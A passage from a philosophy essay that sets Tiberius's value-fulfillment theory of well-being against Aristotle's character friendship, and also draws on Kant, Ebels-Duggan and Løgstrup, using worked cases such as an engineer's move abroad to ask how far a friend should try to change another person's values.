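- The values are truly harmful to the person.
- The person could change.
- The helper has the right kind of relationship with her, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in communicating and how far their lives are intertwined.
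- The helper is in a good position to know all of this.

Tiberius argues that if a friend stays in an abusive relationship and puts her children at risk by staying, her values almost certainly need to change. Her friends may even have a duty to intervene in some way. Tiberius also thinks it might be necessary to override the values of someone who has become addicted to drugs or joined a cult. The conditions apply to advice as well as to force, but they become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. A teacher whose student has asked for guidance can suggest a change of goals without meeting the standard for coercion.

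No formula combines the parts of the third condition. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither can assume that the other wishes them well. Many parents deeply want what is good for their children but still give poor advice because they see their adult children as they were when they were young. A therapist can help with less intimate knowledge of a person than a friend would need, because she knows more about people in general.

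Reginster praises this part of the book but says little about it, because he thinks the same problems arise on any conception of well-being. He is right about character friends, who also have to find out what is going wrong in someone's life and decide how to raise it, and who are as likely to be resented. So the difficulty of helping people fulfill their own values is no reason to prefer Aristotle's model.

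Both kinds of helper need information about the person, but Tiberius's helper needs more of it. A character friend who believes that honesty is good for everyone can conclude that it is good for Marta without asking her. Tiberius's helper has to find out what Marta cares about, and may have to discover it from feelings she has never put into words. But a character friend who is mistaken about what is good for everyone will give bad advice to every friend, and listening to those friends may not correct the mistake.

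### Joe's church and the case for humility

Tiberius takes the example of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian, from the *New York Times Magazine* article "Living the Good Lie". Joe deeply values his religious identity and his church, which completely rejects his sexuality. If he also values having satisfying romantic relationships, he cannot fulfill all his values together.

Tiberius says that, given her own beliefs about such religions, she would probably try to talk Joe into joining a different church, but she gives reasons to doubt that this would help him. Joe may be unable to shake the belief that he would be damned forever for living as a gay man, in which case a more welcoming church might bring him no peace. He may not care very much about romance. And by suggesting that he switch churches, his friend may show that she doesn't understand what his religion means to him. Joe would then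 lose confidence in one of the few people he can discuss the problem with.

Tiberius allows that a friend might still try to change Joe's mind about his church, or about damnation. She thinks it is hard to know what to do for Joe, and she counts it in favor of her theory that the theory explains why. This will not satisfy someone who wants a theory to settle such cases, but the method does give Joe's friend something to do before offering a solution. The friend can find out how much romance matters to him, what he gets from this church that he could not get from another, and whether he has ever managed to doubt its teaching.

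Joe's case also shows how easily helpers can rely on their own values instead of the other person's. The first solution that occurred to Tiberius suited her own view of religion. *Values as Stars to Steer By* (Matthews, 2019) reports that her book connects this kind of mistake with "egocentric bias". When people try to imagine someone else's situation, they tend to imagine themselves in that person's circumstances, when they need to imagine being that person. For example, a secular friend who pictures herself in Joe's church will naturally picture herself leaving it.

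Tiberius's remedy is humility. A humble friend is less certain of her powers of observation and, in words Matthews quotes, "disposed to question her assumptions about what other people are like". She often helps most by listening. In *Books & Papers*, Tiberius describes humility as a set of habits that people must cultivate, because they tend to think they know what is good for others without really understanding what it is like to be them.

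A friend who is humble in this sense can still point out conflicts among someone's values, suggest better ways of pursuing them, and use her own point of view to help the other person picture a better life that is within reach. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association interview, Tiberius adds that a friend with enough skill and intimacy can tell someone that she is fixating on something trivial that doesn't really matter to her. The risk is that a humble friend will keep quiet for too long, because someone who always doubts her own judgment may doubt it even when a friend is in danger. In that situation, Tiberius's remarks about the abusive relationship are a better guide than her remarks about humility.

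### The objection from depression

If well-being consists in fulfilling one's values, it is unclear how well life is going for a person so depressed that she values nothing. Reginster agrees that Tiberius can deny that this person's life is going well, because the person has no values to fulfill. But he doubts that Tiberius is entitled to her further claim that such a life goes badly. The depressed person doesn't care that she values nothing, so calling her life bad seems to judge it by something outside her own point of view, which Tiberius's theory is supposed to rule out.

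Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as one for desire theories. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, points out that depression can reduce a person's motivation to do things and the pleasure she gets from them. He quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel, then published one to good reviews while depressed and did not care. Tully's most extreme example comes from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks and no longer responded to threats or punishment. If they had no desires left, a desire theory seems to imply that they were not badly off and that freedom would not have been good for them, conclusions Tully calls absurd.

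Tiberius can answer much of this by denying that most depressed people have stopped valuing things. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, discusses a man who had electroshock therapy hoping to be well enough for his son's wedding, but on the day could not get out of bed. He said it broke his heart. Depression took away his motivation, but he plainly still cared about the wedding, so he failed at something he valued.

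Someone who feels nothing may still have values. Tiberius defines valuing as a pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to feel, act and judge in certain ways, and people can have a tendency that something prevents from showing. A mother under anesthetic still values her children. In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu (2025) makes a similar argument for desire theories: depression masks desires people still have, and it is bad for them when these desires go unsatisfied.

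According to Mariqueo-Russell, Tully rejects the idea of masked desires partly because it would imply that satisfying them does a person good. But a depressed man whose family cooks his favorite dinner may get nothing from it. This objection is weaker against Tiberius than against a desire theorist, because she thinks fulfilling a value includes keeping up the positive feelings that belong to it. Her theory also explains Solomon's case better than a simple desire theory does, because he had achieved what he wanted but, without any joy in it, had not fully fulfilled the value.

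For people who have lost their values altogether, Tiberius's best reply is that well-being depends on fulfillment over time. A depressed person who values nothing now valued things last year and may do so again, and each month of depression deprives her of fulfillment she could have had. According to the University of Kansas, Raibley and Tiberius also hold that caring about things wholeheartedly is good for people in itself, so she is missing that good too. Either way, a friend has a strong reason to help her get treatment, even if she says she doesn't care whether she recovers.

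The reply may not satisfy Reginster, because missing something good is different from being in a bad state. Mariqueo-Russell admits this about desire theories, and suggests that a person with no desires may be deprived rather than badly off. That is hard to believe of the prisoners Frankl described. Reginster proposes that the depressed person's life is bad because her emotional nature includes a need to care about something. But if Tiberius agreed, she would be accepting that something can be good for a person whether or not the person values it. She has since returned to the problem with the psychologist Colin DeYoung, in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* (2022). They use people's aversions to explain why pain and nausea are bad for them, and argue that a theory informed by psychology can also account for the worst kind of depression. If they are wrong, the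 theory misdescribes a small number of people in a terrible condition, but a helper who followed it would still try to end that condition.

### The objection from self-sacrifice

Tiberius's example of self-sacrifice is Dahlia, who devotes all her time and money to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she values. Most people would say she is sacrificing her own well-being for a moral cause. But if a life goes well to the extent that a person fulfills her values, and Dahlia values this cause most, she seems to be doing what is best for herself.

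Tiberius agrees that a theory of well-being should not make moral sacrifice impossible by definition. She answers that Dahlia gives up fulfillment over her whole life for what she values most at the moment. Some desire theorists give a similar defense. Mariqueo-Russell describes Chris Heathwood's view that people can knowingly act on their strongest present desire and end up with less of what they want over a lifetime. For example, a young woman who gives most of her money to charity may foresee that she will be poorer in middle age.

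Reginster objects that not every act that harms the agent is a sacrifice. If Dahlia did not foresee the harm, she made a mistake, and if she foresaw it but could not resist, she was weak-willed. To sacrifice herself, she must knowingly give up her own good for something she considers more important. Reginster thinks this is impossible on Tiberius's theory, because the theory makes a person's interest at any time depend on how strongly her various values bear on her situation. If Dahlia gives each value the proper weight and the climate outweighs the rest, the campaign is in her interest, and if she weighs them improperly, she is being irrational. He adds that Dahlia might be unable to live with herself if she did anything else, in which case the campaign could be part of the most fulfilling life open to her.

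Tiberius's best reply is to separate how important Dahlia thinks the climate is from how much fulfillment the campaign will bring her. Bob's case shows that the two can differ, since giving everything to one value usually lowers a person's total fulfillment. Dahlia might know that her life would be more fulfilling if she campaigned three days a week and spent the rest with her family. She might still campaign full time because she cares more about preventing floods and famines than about how well her own life goes. That would be irrational only if reason always required people to put their own well-being first, and Tiberius doesn't have to accept that it does.

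If Dahlia really could not live with herself otherwise, Tiberius has to say that she is not sacrificing her well-being overall. This seems reasonable, because although Dahlia has given up a great deal, every other life open to her would have been worse by her own standards.

Mariqueo-Russell offers desire theorists another explanation, which would help Tiberius less. On this view, people sometimes act on a weaker desire that moves them more strongly, like someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when he would much rather be in the park. But Mariqueo-Russell explains weakness of will in the same way, and Reginster's point was that sacrifice is different from weakness. Dahlia is choosing the value she thinks matters most, knowing what she will give up, rather than giving in to a lesser one.

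If Dahlia can knowingly put the cause ahead of her own well-being, a friend who helps her run the campaign may help her succeed at what she values most but leave her worse off. A friend who cared only about her well-being would try to persuade her to take some evenings off.

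## Where the two models give different advice

Dahlia puts a moral cause ahead of her own well-being. Marta, the engineer who wants help planning a move abroad, may be doing the reverse, since her sister will have to care for their sick father if Marta goes. How far the two kinds of helper disagree about Marta depends on what else she cares about, which she doesn't say in her request.

### Marta's request in three versions

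Suppose that Marta values both her professional standing and being a good daughter, much as Bob values both his work and his family. She visits her father most weekends, enjoys it, and feels guilty when she misses a visit. A value-fulfillment helper would bring up her father before discussing the visa, because a better job that ended the visits might leave Marta less fulfilled overall. The helper might ask whether the firm would accept a one-year contract, or whether the higher salary could pay for a carer.

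A character friend would bring up the father too, but would not necessarily tell Marta to stay. In IX.2 Aristotle says that a man should not give his father preference in everything, just as he does not sacrifice everything to Zeus. He does think that children should help feed their parents before anyone else, because they owe their own nourishment to them, and that a man should apparently ransom his father from brigands even before himself. But he says that such questions are hard to settle precisely. A friend who followed Aristotle could be happy with the one-year contract if it left the father in good hands.

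The two helpers could still disagree about how much weight the father deserves. If Marta cares about him but cares far more about her standing, the value-fulfillment helper starts from that ranking, while the character friend may think it is wrong. In practice they would probably make similar suggestions.

Now suppose that Marta doesn't value being a good daughter but would if she thought about it. She has been busy for years and has left family matters to her sister. She sleeps badly after her sister's phone calls and has never asked herself why. Tiberius thinks that people can learn about unnoticed parts of their well-being from their feelings, as Bernard Reginster explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So the value-fulfillment helper has grounds for asking about the calls. The character friend would also raise the subject, but wouldn't need the bad nights as evidence. If the calls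 upset Marta only because her sister is rude about her job, the value-fulfillment helper might have to drop the subject, but the character friend would not.

Finally, suppose that Marta has thought about her father at length and still feels little for him, although he was a decent parent. She knows that her sister will be exhausted and doesn't mind. She enjoys her work, her career has gone as she hoped, and she will probably look back on it with satisfaction. Her values are selfish, but they are settled and consistent, and she is fulfilling them. A value-fulfillment helper therefore has no reason to criticize the move, which on Tiberius's theory is good for her. A character friend would think that Marta's indifference to her family makes her own life worse, even if she never feels it.

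| What Marta values | Character friend | Value-fulfillment helper |
|---|---|---|
| Her standing and being a good daughter | She should arrange her father's care before going, because a good person would | She should arrange her father's care before going, because otherwise she fails at something she values |
| Her standing, though on reflection she would also value being a good daughter | She should think about her father first, because she is neglecting something good | She should think about her father first, because her feelings suggest that she cares about him |
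| Her standing, and reflection would not change this | Going is bad for her, because selfishness is bad for anyone | Going is good for her, because it serves all her values |

A real friend could seldom be sure that Marta was content, as she is in the last row. Jason Raibley, Tiberius's co-author, points out that someone who is building up money and contacts may have no time to enjoy them. He also says psychologists have found that people tend to find family relationships rewarding in themselves, according to the University of Kansas. A value-fulfillment helper could reasonably ask Marta whether she is as content as she seems, but would have to accept her contentment if her answers were convincing and it lasted for years.

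### Objecting for the family's sake

A value-fulfillment helper who thinks the move is good for the contented Marta can still object to it, because Tiberius's theory is only about well-being and the helper has her own moral views. She can tell Marta that it is unfair to leave her sister alone with their father, and a character friend might use the same words.

The two would have different reasons, and this affects what else they could honestly say. The character friend could add that Marta herself will be better off if she listens, while the value-fulfillment helper would have to admit to asking Marta to give something up for other people.

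The two helpers would also react differently if the circumstances changed. Suppose a cousin whom the father adores offers to move in with him, and the sister is delighted. Marta's departure now hurts nobody, so the value-fulfillment helper no longer has an objection. The character friend may still be troubled, because Marta is someone who would have let her family struggle. The friend assumes that good character is part of what is good for any person, whether or not they care about it. Tiberius rejects this assumption.

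### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle's main argument for the premise is in I.7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He has said that eudaimonia, or living well, is the highest human good, and he wants to explain what it consists in. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. When something has a function, as a flute player or a sculptor does, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function. It would be odd if carpenters and tanners had one, and eyes and hands had one, but a human being as such had none.
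3. This function must be distinctive of human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, so the human function must be activity that involves reason.
4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtues that belong to it. A good lyre player does what any lyre player does, but does it well.
5. So the human good is rational activity that expresses virtue, over a complete life.

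If the argument works, the contented Marta is missing part of her good, like a lyre player who plays badly but likes the sound.

The claim modern readers most often doubt is that human beings have a function. Carpenters have a function because people want things made of wood, but nobody uses human beings as such for anything. Aristotle's defenders reply that by "function" he means a characteristic activity, so a living thing does well when it lives as its kind characteristically lives. *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* describes a recent theory of this sort, which Tiberius associates with the philosopher Philippa Foot. On that theory, a person's nature depends largely on what is normal for human beings, not on what that person happens to like. Tiberius objects that someone who differs from other people may then have no real interest in pursuing what is, according to the theory,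 her own good.

Even if the human function is to use reason, Marta uses hers very well. She compares contracts, foresees problems and keeps to her plans. Aristotle believes she would need the virtues of character to reason well about how to live, but he has to argue for that separately, and he spends much of the rest of the *Ethics* trying to.

The most serious difficulty is the old objection that an excellent human being may not be doing what is best for himself. A good flute player, for example, may ruin her wrists by playing well. To conclude that Marta is worse off, Aristotle also has to claim that human excellence benefits whoever has it, and anyone who doubts that character is part of Marta's good will doubt that too.

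### Are bad people at odds with themselves?

Aristotle's discussion of bad people in IX.4 is more useful to a friend, because it describes how they feel. He lists the usual marks of friendship, such as wishing someone well, enjoying their company and sharing their joys and griefs, and says that a good man has the same attitudes toward himself. A good man desires the same things with his whole soul, and he likes his own company because he has pleasant memories and good hopes. Bad people want one thing and have an appetite for another, and they soon regret their pleasures. When they are alone they remember what they have done, so they look for company.

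If this were true of everyone with a bad character, Tiberius could accept most of it, because her theory already implies that people in permanent conflict with themselves are doing badly. The two models would then agree about selfish people, since none of them would be contented like Marta.

However, Aristotle seems to leave room for her. In the same chapter he says that most people, "poor creatures though they may be", appear to have the marks of self-love insofar as they are satisfied with themselves and think they are good. He firmly denies this only of thoroughly bad people. In Book VII he describes a self-indulgent man who has no regrets and pursues pleasure because he thinks it right. Julia Annas, who noticed the conflict between the two books, dismisses IX.4 as moralizing that Aristotle took from Plato and that doesn't fit the rest of his ethics.

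Gooding (2019), in *The Social Achievement of Self-Understanding*, tries to reconcile the two books. On his interpretation, vicious people have no settled idea of a good life and take as their goal whatever they want at the moment. A self-controlled person resists bad appetites, and a weak-willed person gives in to them against his own judgment. A vicious person's appetites have grown so strong that his judgment no longer opposes them, but what he pursues today conflicts with what he will pursue tomorrow.

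Gooding gives a good reason for reading Aristotle this way. If vicious people had firm bad principles, some people would be too weak-willed to live up to them, like a mobster who feels a moment's pity and doesn't pull the trigger. Aristotle knows such people exist, but he usually places everyone on one scale from virtue to vice.

This makes Aristotle more consistent, but it also means that IX.4 doesn't apply to the contented Marta. She has a definite idea of a good life and has lived by it for twenty years. Gooding thinks that people who live up to their own standards can make sense of their lives and love themselves, even if their standards are mistaken. He adds that the standards can't be too mistaken, but caring too much about one's career is probably within that limit. IX.4 might give a friend reason to think Marta was badly off if she could never bear an evening alone, but not if she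 is happy with her own company.

### The contented wrongdoer

Marta's selfishness is fairly ordinary. A worse case would be a landlord who cheats elderly tenants out of their deposits for forty years and is never caught. He loves his wife and children, is proud of his cunning, and dies at ninety without regrets. If good character is part of everyone's good, being honest would have made him better off in one respect, even if it had left him poorer and no happier, though many people would struggle to say what he lost.

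A defender of the premise could answer that hardly anyone would want such a life for their own child. *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* makes the related point that most people think raising children well includes teaching them to want to be productive and decent. But parents also care about the people their children will deal with, and they know most swindlers are less lucky than this landlord. So parents' hopes are only weak evidence that the landlord was badly off.

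Fritts argues in *Well-Being and Moral Constraints* that someone can deny that horrible acts add to a wrongdoer's well-being without adopting an objective theory. She proposes that well-being involves several values, that some objective goods also exist, even if they don't contribute to well-being directly, and that some of these values and goods are bound up with each other. For example, a scientist who values discovery might get nothing she values from faking her results, because discovery requires truth. Something similar may be true of the landlord if he values being a man whom others can respect. This is harder to apply to Marta, who does her engineering well and has earned her standing.

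Tiberius accepts that people like the landlord can live well, but she does not think those who disagree are simply confused. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, she suggests that the two answers come from two important perspectives on well-being that serve different practical interests. Raising a child and helping an adult might be two such interests. A young child has few settled values, so parents have to ask what it would be good for the child to care about. Marta's friend is dealing with a woman in her forties who has already decided. On this suggestion, the character friend is asking a sensible question about well-being, but it suits a parent better than a friend.

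### Railton's argument

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton gave the now-standard reason for tying a person's good to their own outlook. He wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must be connected with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, if they were rational and aware. Denying this, he argued, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". His claim covers only things that are good for a person in themselves, so a medicine can still be good for someone who finds nothing attractive about it.

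Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the thought with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be strange to insist that Ann's work, family and religion are good for her in themselves because such things are good for most people. By the same reasoning, if the contented Marta thought clearly, knew everything relevant about her father, and still saw nothing attractive in being a better daughter, being one would not in itself be good for her.

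This conclusion is only about Marta's well-being, which Hawkins (2019) calls prudential value in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, so it could still be morally wrong for her to go.

An Aristotelian might reply that a fully rational Marta would be drawn to virtue, because someone who can't see why her father matters is reasoning badly. But this reply meets Railton's condition only by defining rationality to include good character, and someone who doubts that character is part of Marta's good is unlikely to accept that definition.

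A more promising reply is that the connection between a person's good and her attitudes can be quite loose. Fanciullo proposes that something can be good for a person only if she has some positive feeling in connection with it, and he believes that hedonists, desire theorists and objective theorists should all accept this condition. He thinks the most common interpretation of Railton, which he calls the Resonance Constraint, is too strict. On that interpretation, something is good for a person only if she values it. Infants and dogs can't value things in the required sense, but health is surely good for them. Fanciullo also imagines someone who spends her life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoys all of it, but doesn't value enjoyment. On the strict interpretation, her enjoyment does her no good, and her life goes no better than one spent staring at a wall without any feeling.

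The looser condition allows the character friend to say more. Perhaps Marta would never come to think that being a good daughter matters, but would enjoy her father's stories and feel pleased when her sister got a night's sleep. Then becoming a better daughter could be good for her even though she doesn't value it. Tiberius could agree that the enjoyment was good for Marta, if she values enjoyment, but not that being a better daughter was. Even under the looser condition, though, the friend couldn't say that kindness would be good for Marta if she would find every part of it tedious for the rest of her life.

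Aristotle might not say that either. According to Gooding, he thinks that living well includes being aware that one's activity is good, and that people with this awareness take pleasure in it. A daughter who stayed at home and resented every hour would not yet be living well. But Aristotle would also say that Marta is missing something now, and that her failure to find it attractive is part of what is wrong with her. Railton's argument can prove him wrong only by assuming that a person can be both rational and selfish. Still, a friend who took Aristotle's side would be telling Marta that the change is good for her without being able to point to any benefit she could recognize.

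### The grass counter and the adapted slave

If a person's good depends on what she values, foolish or damaged values seem able to turn a bad life into a good one. Reginster raises this problem in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews with two cases from Tiberius's book. One is a happy grass counter, like Rawls's mathematician. The other is a slave who has come to value his slavery because he has adapted to oppression. Reginster finds it hard to believe that either life is going well. He thinks it only seems so to the person living it, because that person's values are flawed.

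Tiberius accepts that either life could be going well, but thinks a helper can often find fault with such values from the person's own point of view. A grass counter who also cares about her health or her friends, as almost everyone does, is probably neglecting them. If the slave values his children, he has to live knowing that his owner can sell them. He might also stop endorsing his situation if he understood how he came to accept it. A helper would also consider whether he could fulfill more of his values if he were free.

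This is a good answer for nearly all real people, but it does not cover a grass counter who has no other values and never feels bored or lonely, or a slave who would be just as content after any amount of reflection. It may be tolerable to accept that the grass counter is living well. People who find her life empty may be showing the egocentric bias Tiberius warns helpers about, by imagining themselves in her place with their own need for company and variety.

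The slave is a harder case, because the people who profit from his contentment may also have caused it. Tiberius can say that they wrong him terribly no matter how he feels, just as she can say that Marta treats her sister unfairly. But many people will think that slavery has also harmed him, whether or not he minds, and a theory that doesn't imply this in every case has a real weakness.

However, neither case gives much support to the premise about character. The grass counter may be honest and kind to everyone she meets, and the slave is the victim of other people's bad character. If their lives lack something, it is more likely achievement, knowledge or freedom. A list of objective goods could include all three and leave out virtue. By that list, the contented Marta would be doing very well, since she is free, knows a lot and has achieved a great deal. So someone convinced by the grass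 counter has a reason to believe in objective goods, but needs a further argument that unselfishness is one of them.

### Requiring both worth and endorsement

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing can make a person's life better unless they endorse it, meaning they see it as a valuable part of their life. But he also thought that people can be wrong about what makes a life good. Together these claims suggest a compromise between the two models, in which something is good for a person only if it is objectively worthwhile and the person endorses it.

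The compromise gives plausible answers in the hard cases. Ann doesn't endorse her job, so it does not benefit her. Counting grass does not benefit the grass counter, and slavery does not benefit the slave, because neither is worthwhile.

Under the compromise, staying at home would not make the contented Marta better off as a daughter, because she sees nothing valuable in being one. Going abroad would benefit her if the engineering she would do there is worthwhile, though perhaps not if she wants only to be admired. If she came to endorse being a good daughter, she would gain a good she now lacks. So a character friend who accepted the compromise would have a reason to try to change how Marta sees her father, but could not claim that making her stay against her will would benefit her. On Tiberius's theory, even that change of heart would be good for Marta only if it increased her total fulfillment,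 and she is already very fulfilled.

One problem with the compromise is the timing of endorsement. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that Dworkin makes concessions about interference that people later endorse, then tries to limit these concessions arbitrarily. Suppose that Marta's sister hides the letter offering her the post. Marta stays, becomes close to her father, and ten years later is glad that she did. If her later endorsement counts, her sister benefited her by deceiving her. If it doesn't count because it resulted from deception, Dworkin has to explain which influences invalidate an endorsement, which is difficult because people acquire most of their values through influences they did not choose. *Liberalism and Paternalism* adds that he concentrates on profound convictions, although people often hold convictions without much reflection. An engineer, for example, might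 put her career first only because all her colleagues do.

Most of this debate is about what the state may do. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) defends the endorsement requirement against arguments by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and Richard Arneson, including one about mild coercion. Timing is less of a problem for a friend who only talks to Marta. If the friend openly gives Marta reasons and she changes her mind, her new endorsement isn't suspect.

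The requirement also seems too strong, for much the same reason as the Resonance Constraint. A woman might think friendship is trivial but have two loyal friends and laugh with them every week. It is hard to believe that these friendships do her no good until she changes her opinion of friendship. The compromise would be more plausible if it required only some positive feeling, as Fanciullo does, and not full endorsement.

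With that change, the character friend's premise becomes that good character is good for anyone who would find some satisfaction in it. This is easier to defend because it no longer implies that virtue would benefit someone who found no satisfaction in it. It still assumes that virtue is one of the worthwhile things that benefit the people who have them, which the function argument did not prove. Most people in Marta's position would find some satisfaction in looking after their father, so a friend could honestly tell them that doing so would make their lives better. The contented Marta might be an exception. If she is, a friend who wants to object to the move will do better to talk about her father and sister than about what is good for her.

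## Whether improving another person is a friend's business

Even if the character friend is right that the contented Marta would live better if she cared more about her father, her friends might have no business trying to make her care. She would probably also live better if she slept more and learned to cook, and most friends leave such things to her. Jennifer Whiting counts reminding a friend of what is valuable as part of caring about her, but other philosophers who take character just as seriously doubt that anyone should take charge of another person's character.

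### Kant on other people's perfection

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant says everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, stress that Kant does not allow these to be swapped. He thinks we have no duty to make other people perfect, or to make ourselves happy, since we want that anyway.

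Kant argues for the second claim at 6:386, in the standard numbering of his works. In outline:

1. A person's perfection, as a person, consists in being able to set her own ends according to her own idea of duty.
2. Only she can do this.
3. Nobody can have a duty to do something that only another person can do.
4. So nobody has a duty to perfect anyone else.

If a friend nagged Marta into staying at home, Marta would do what a devoted daughter does, but she would not have made caring for her father an end of her own.

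Other people owe Marta help with her happiness, and she decides what that includes. Kant says that helpers cannot do good to anyone by following their own idea of happiness, except to young children and the insane. Kant adds that a helper may refuse to give Marta things he doesn't think will make her happy, as long as she has no right to them. He should not help with immoral ends, and he should avoid tempting her into anything she might later feel guilty about. So a Kantian friend could help with the visa, but not with hiding the departure date from her sister.

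Later in the same book, at 6:470, Kant says that friends have a duty of love to point out each other's faults, because doing so is for the other person's good. This passage can fit with the earlier one, although Kant seems to be asserting the duty he has just denied. On Baron and Fahmy's reading, he thinks people can get help in becoming better, but they have to start the work themselves and stay in charge of it, so friends can only help them reach their own ends. A friend can tell Marta that she always interrupts her sister, but Marta has to do the work of changing.

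Stohr (2022) explains in *Kantian Friendship* that moral friendship, which Kant considers the best kind, can exist only between people who are committed to morality. Each friend already wants to become better, so pointing out a fault helps her with something she is trying to do, much as finding the right visa form would.

Like Kant, Aristotle thought that the best friends must be good people, but Stohr finds a different reason in each philosopher. For Aristotle, whether a friend studies too much and should relax is a matter of fact, and it takes virtue to see such facts, so a bad person cannot reliably do a friend good. Kant worries more about trust. Friends tell each other things that an envious or self-interested person could use against them, so each needs to know that the other has a good will.

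In the passage about faults, Kant warns that a friend who is criticized will feel watched and will fear that he has lost the other's respect. Kant compares love to a force of attraction and respect to a force of repulsion, which keeps even the best friends at a proper distance. Stohr thinks respect can be harder to get right than love, especially between people who are close. If a stranger in the street gives a mother advice about her child, they can both see that he is intruding, but an old friend who does the same may not notice.

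However, the argument at 6:386 shows only that Marta alone can make herself a more devoted daughter. It doesn't follow that a friend would be wrong to hope she becomes one, or to help her. A piano teacher cannot learn the piece for her pupil, but making him a better pianist is still her job.

Kant also has a better reason, which is respect. According to Baron and Fahmy, he thinks that parents may use various tactics to shape a child's character, but that treating an adult this way is disrespectful, even if the motive is kind. This is a convincing objection to managing people, but a weaker one to telling them what one thinks, which treats them as able to judge for themselves.

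The contented Marta remains a difficulty for Kant's account of friends. She isn't trying to be a better daughter, so a friend who criticizes her as a daughter is not helping her with an end she already has. Kant would say she has a duty to improve whether she wants to or not. But a friend who tells her so is asking her to adopt a new end, and Kant's explanation of why friends may correct each other fits this case much less well.

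### Sharing a person's ends

Kyla Ebels-Duggan, an American philosopher who works in Kant's tradition, doubts that love should aim at another person's welfare at all. In *Against Beneficence* (2008) she argues for the shared-ends view, that love directs us to pursue a person's chosen ends with them. Her opponents hold what she calls the benefactor view, that to love someone is to want to promote their good.

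She illustrates the trouble with benefactors through Scobie, the main character of Graham Greene's novel *The Heart of the Matter*. Scobie, a police officer in a British colony in West Africa, feels responsible for the happiness of his wife, Louise. She is miserable there, so he borrows money from a trader of doubtful honesty to send her to South Africa. While she is away, he begins an affair with a young widow, Helen, and soon feels responsible for her happiness too. He lies to Louise to spare her pain, although she already knows about the affair. He finally kills himself, disguising the suicide as a natural death, because he believes both women will be better off without him.

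Scobie works hard to make his wife, Louise, happy, but he treats her happiness as a problem for him to solve and makes the largest decisions about her life without telling her that he is making them. Ebels-Duggan thinks that a person who loves an adult should be more like a partner, and her view has two norms.

One approach is to give weight to the other person's choice of ends. No one has time for everything worth doing. If a friend could learn Portuguese or restore an old boat, and she picks the boat, her choice gives me a reason to help with it, even if I think Portuguese would have been slightly better for her.

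The other norm is to presume that her ends are good. If I can't see the point of restoring a boat that will never leave the yard, I should assume that she sees something in it that I am missing, and perhaps ask her what it is. I don't make her prove the project's value before I help, though I may later find out that I was right to doubt it.

A friend who followed these norms would start with Marta's visa. He would also differ from a value-fulfillment helper, who would first ask whether the move would lead to a more fulfilling life. The difference is clearer with Dahlia, who gives everything to her climate campaign. Tiberius's helper has to ask whether the campaign is good for her, while a friend who shares her ends can join it without asking that.

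The obvious objection is that some people's ends will hurt them. Suppose a woman decides to go back to a violent husband and asks a friend to help carry her boxes. If the friend gives weight to her choice and presumes that it is good, he will help her move. Ebels-Duggan can answer that the friend may overturn this presumption. But if he does so because the woman will get hurt, he seems to be acting out of concern for her welfare, which is what the benefactor view recommends.

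A better answer is that she has other ends. She may want to keep her job and raise her children somewhere safe, and a friend who shares those ends can object because of them. This is close to how Tiberius criticizes a person's values from within, and it will cover most real cases. It does not cover a person so depressed that she has stopped pursuing anything. She has no ends for a friend to share, yet a friend plainly has reason to get her to a doctor.

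So it is hard to do without concern for a person's good. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts argue that we don't need to give up this concern, because it doesn't have to be overbearing. They are responding to philosophers such as David Velleman, who wrote that someone whose love was just a bundle of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Their response draws on the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup.

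Løgstrup, writing in the twentieth century, thought that people always hold something of each other's lives in their hands, even if only a passing mood. He said they should use this power for the other person's good, which is not always what that person asks for. Someone who only ever does as he is asked may be flattering the other person to avoid a confrontation. But Løgstrup also held that another person's will is not in our hands, even though their well-being is. He thought that taking over a decision that belongs to them means seeking more power over them, and he forbade it even when it is for their own sake.

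Løgstrup did not think that this left helpers unable to act. If a stranger has a heart attack in the street, nobody needs to ask about his conception of the good life before calling for help. When two people disagree about what is good, Løgstrup wanted them to talk it over without either assuming that he is right, so that if one gives way, he does so freely. He distrusted people who wanted to spread a settled view of life, because they lose interest in the person in front of them. A century earlier, Kierkegaard had described the aim of love as helping someone "to stand alone—by another's help".

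On this view, Scobie was right to care whether Louise was happy but wrong to try to arrange it behind her back. That seems fairer to him than saying he should have cared about something else. Ebels-Duggan's norms are still good advice for most days, when a friend's ends are harmless and the main temptation is to think we could have chosen better ones for her.

### Influence without instruction

Friends change each other even when neither intends to. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, who objected that mirror theories make the friend too passive, make this central to their own account. In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), they argue that close friends are distinctively ready to let each other direct and interpret them.

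Direction means taking up interests because they are the friend's. A man who has never cared about ballet goes to see it because his friend loves it, and he would not have gone for a colleague. Interpretation means coming to see oneself partly as the friend does. In one of their examples, Judy teases John about always wanting to be right. He had never noticed this, but he recognizes it once she says it, and her way of seeing him becomes part of how he sees himself.

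Judy has no plan to improve John's character, and he might respond by trying to listen more or by becoming rather proud of his stubbornness. A friend like Judy might joke that Marta talks about her father as if he were a difficult client. The joke could stay with Marta for weeks and affect her more than a serious talk would have, even though the friend was only trying to be funny.

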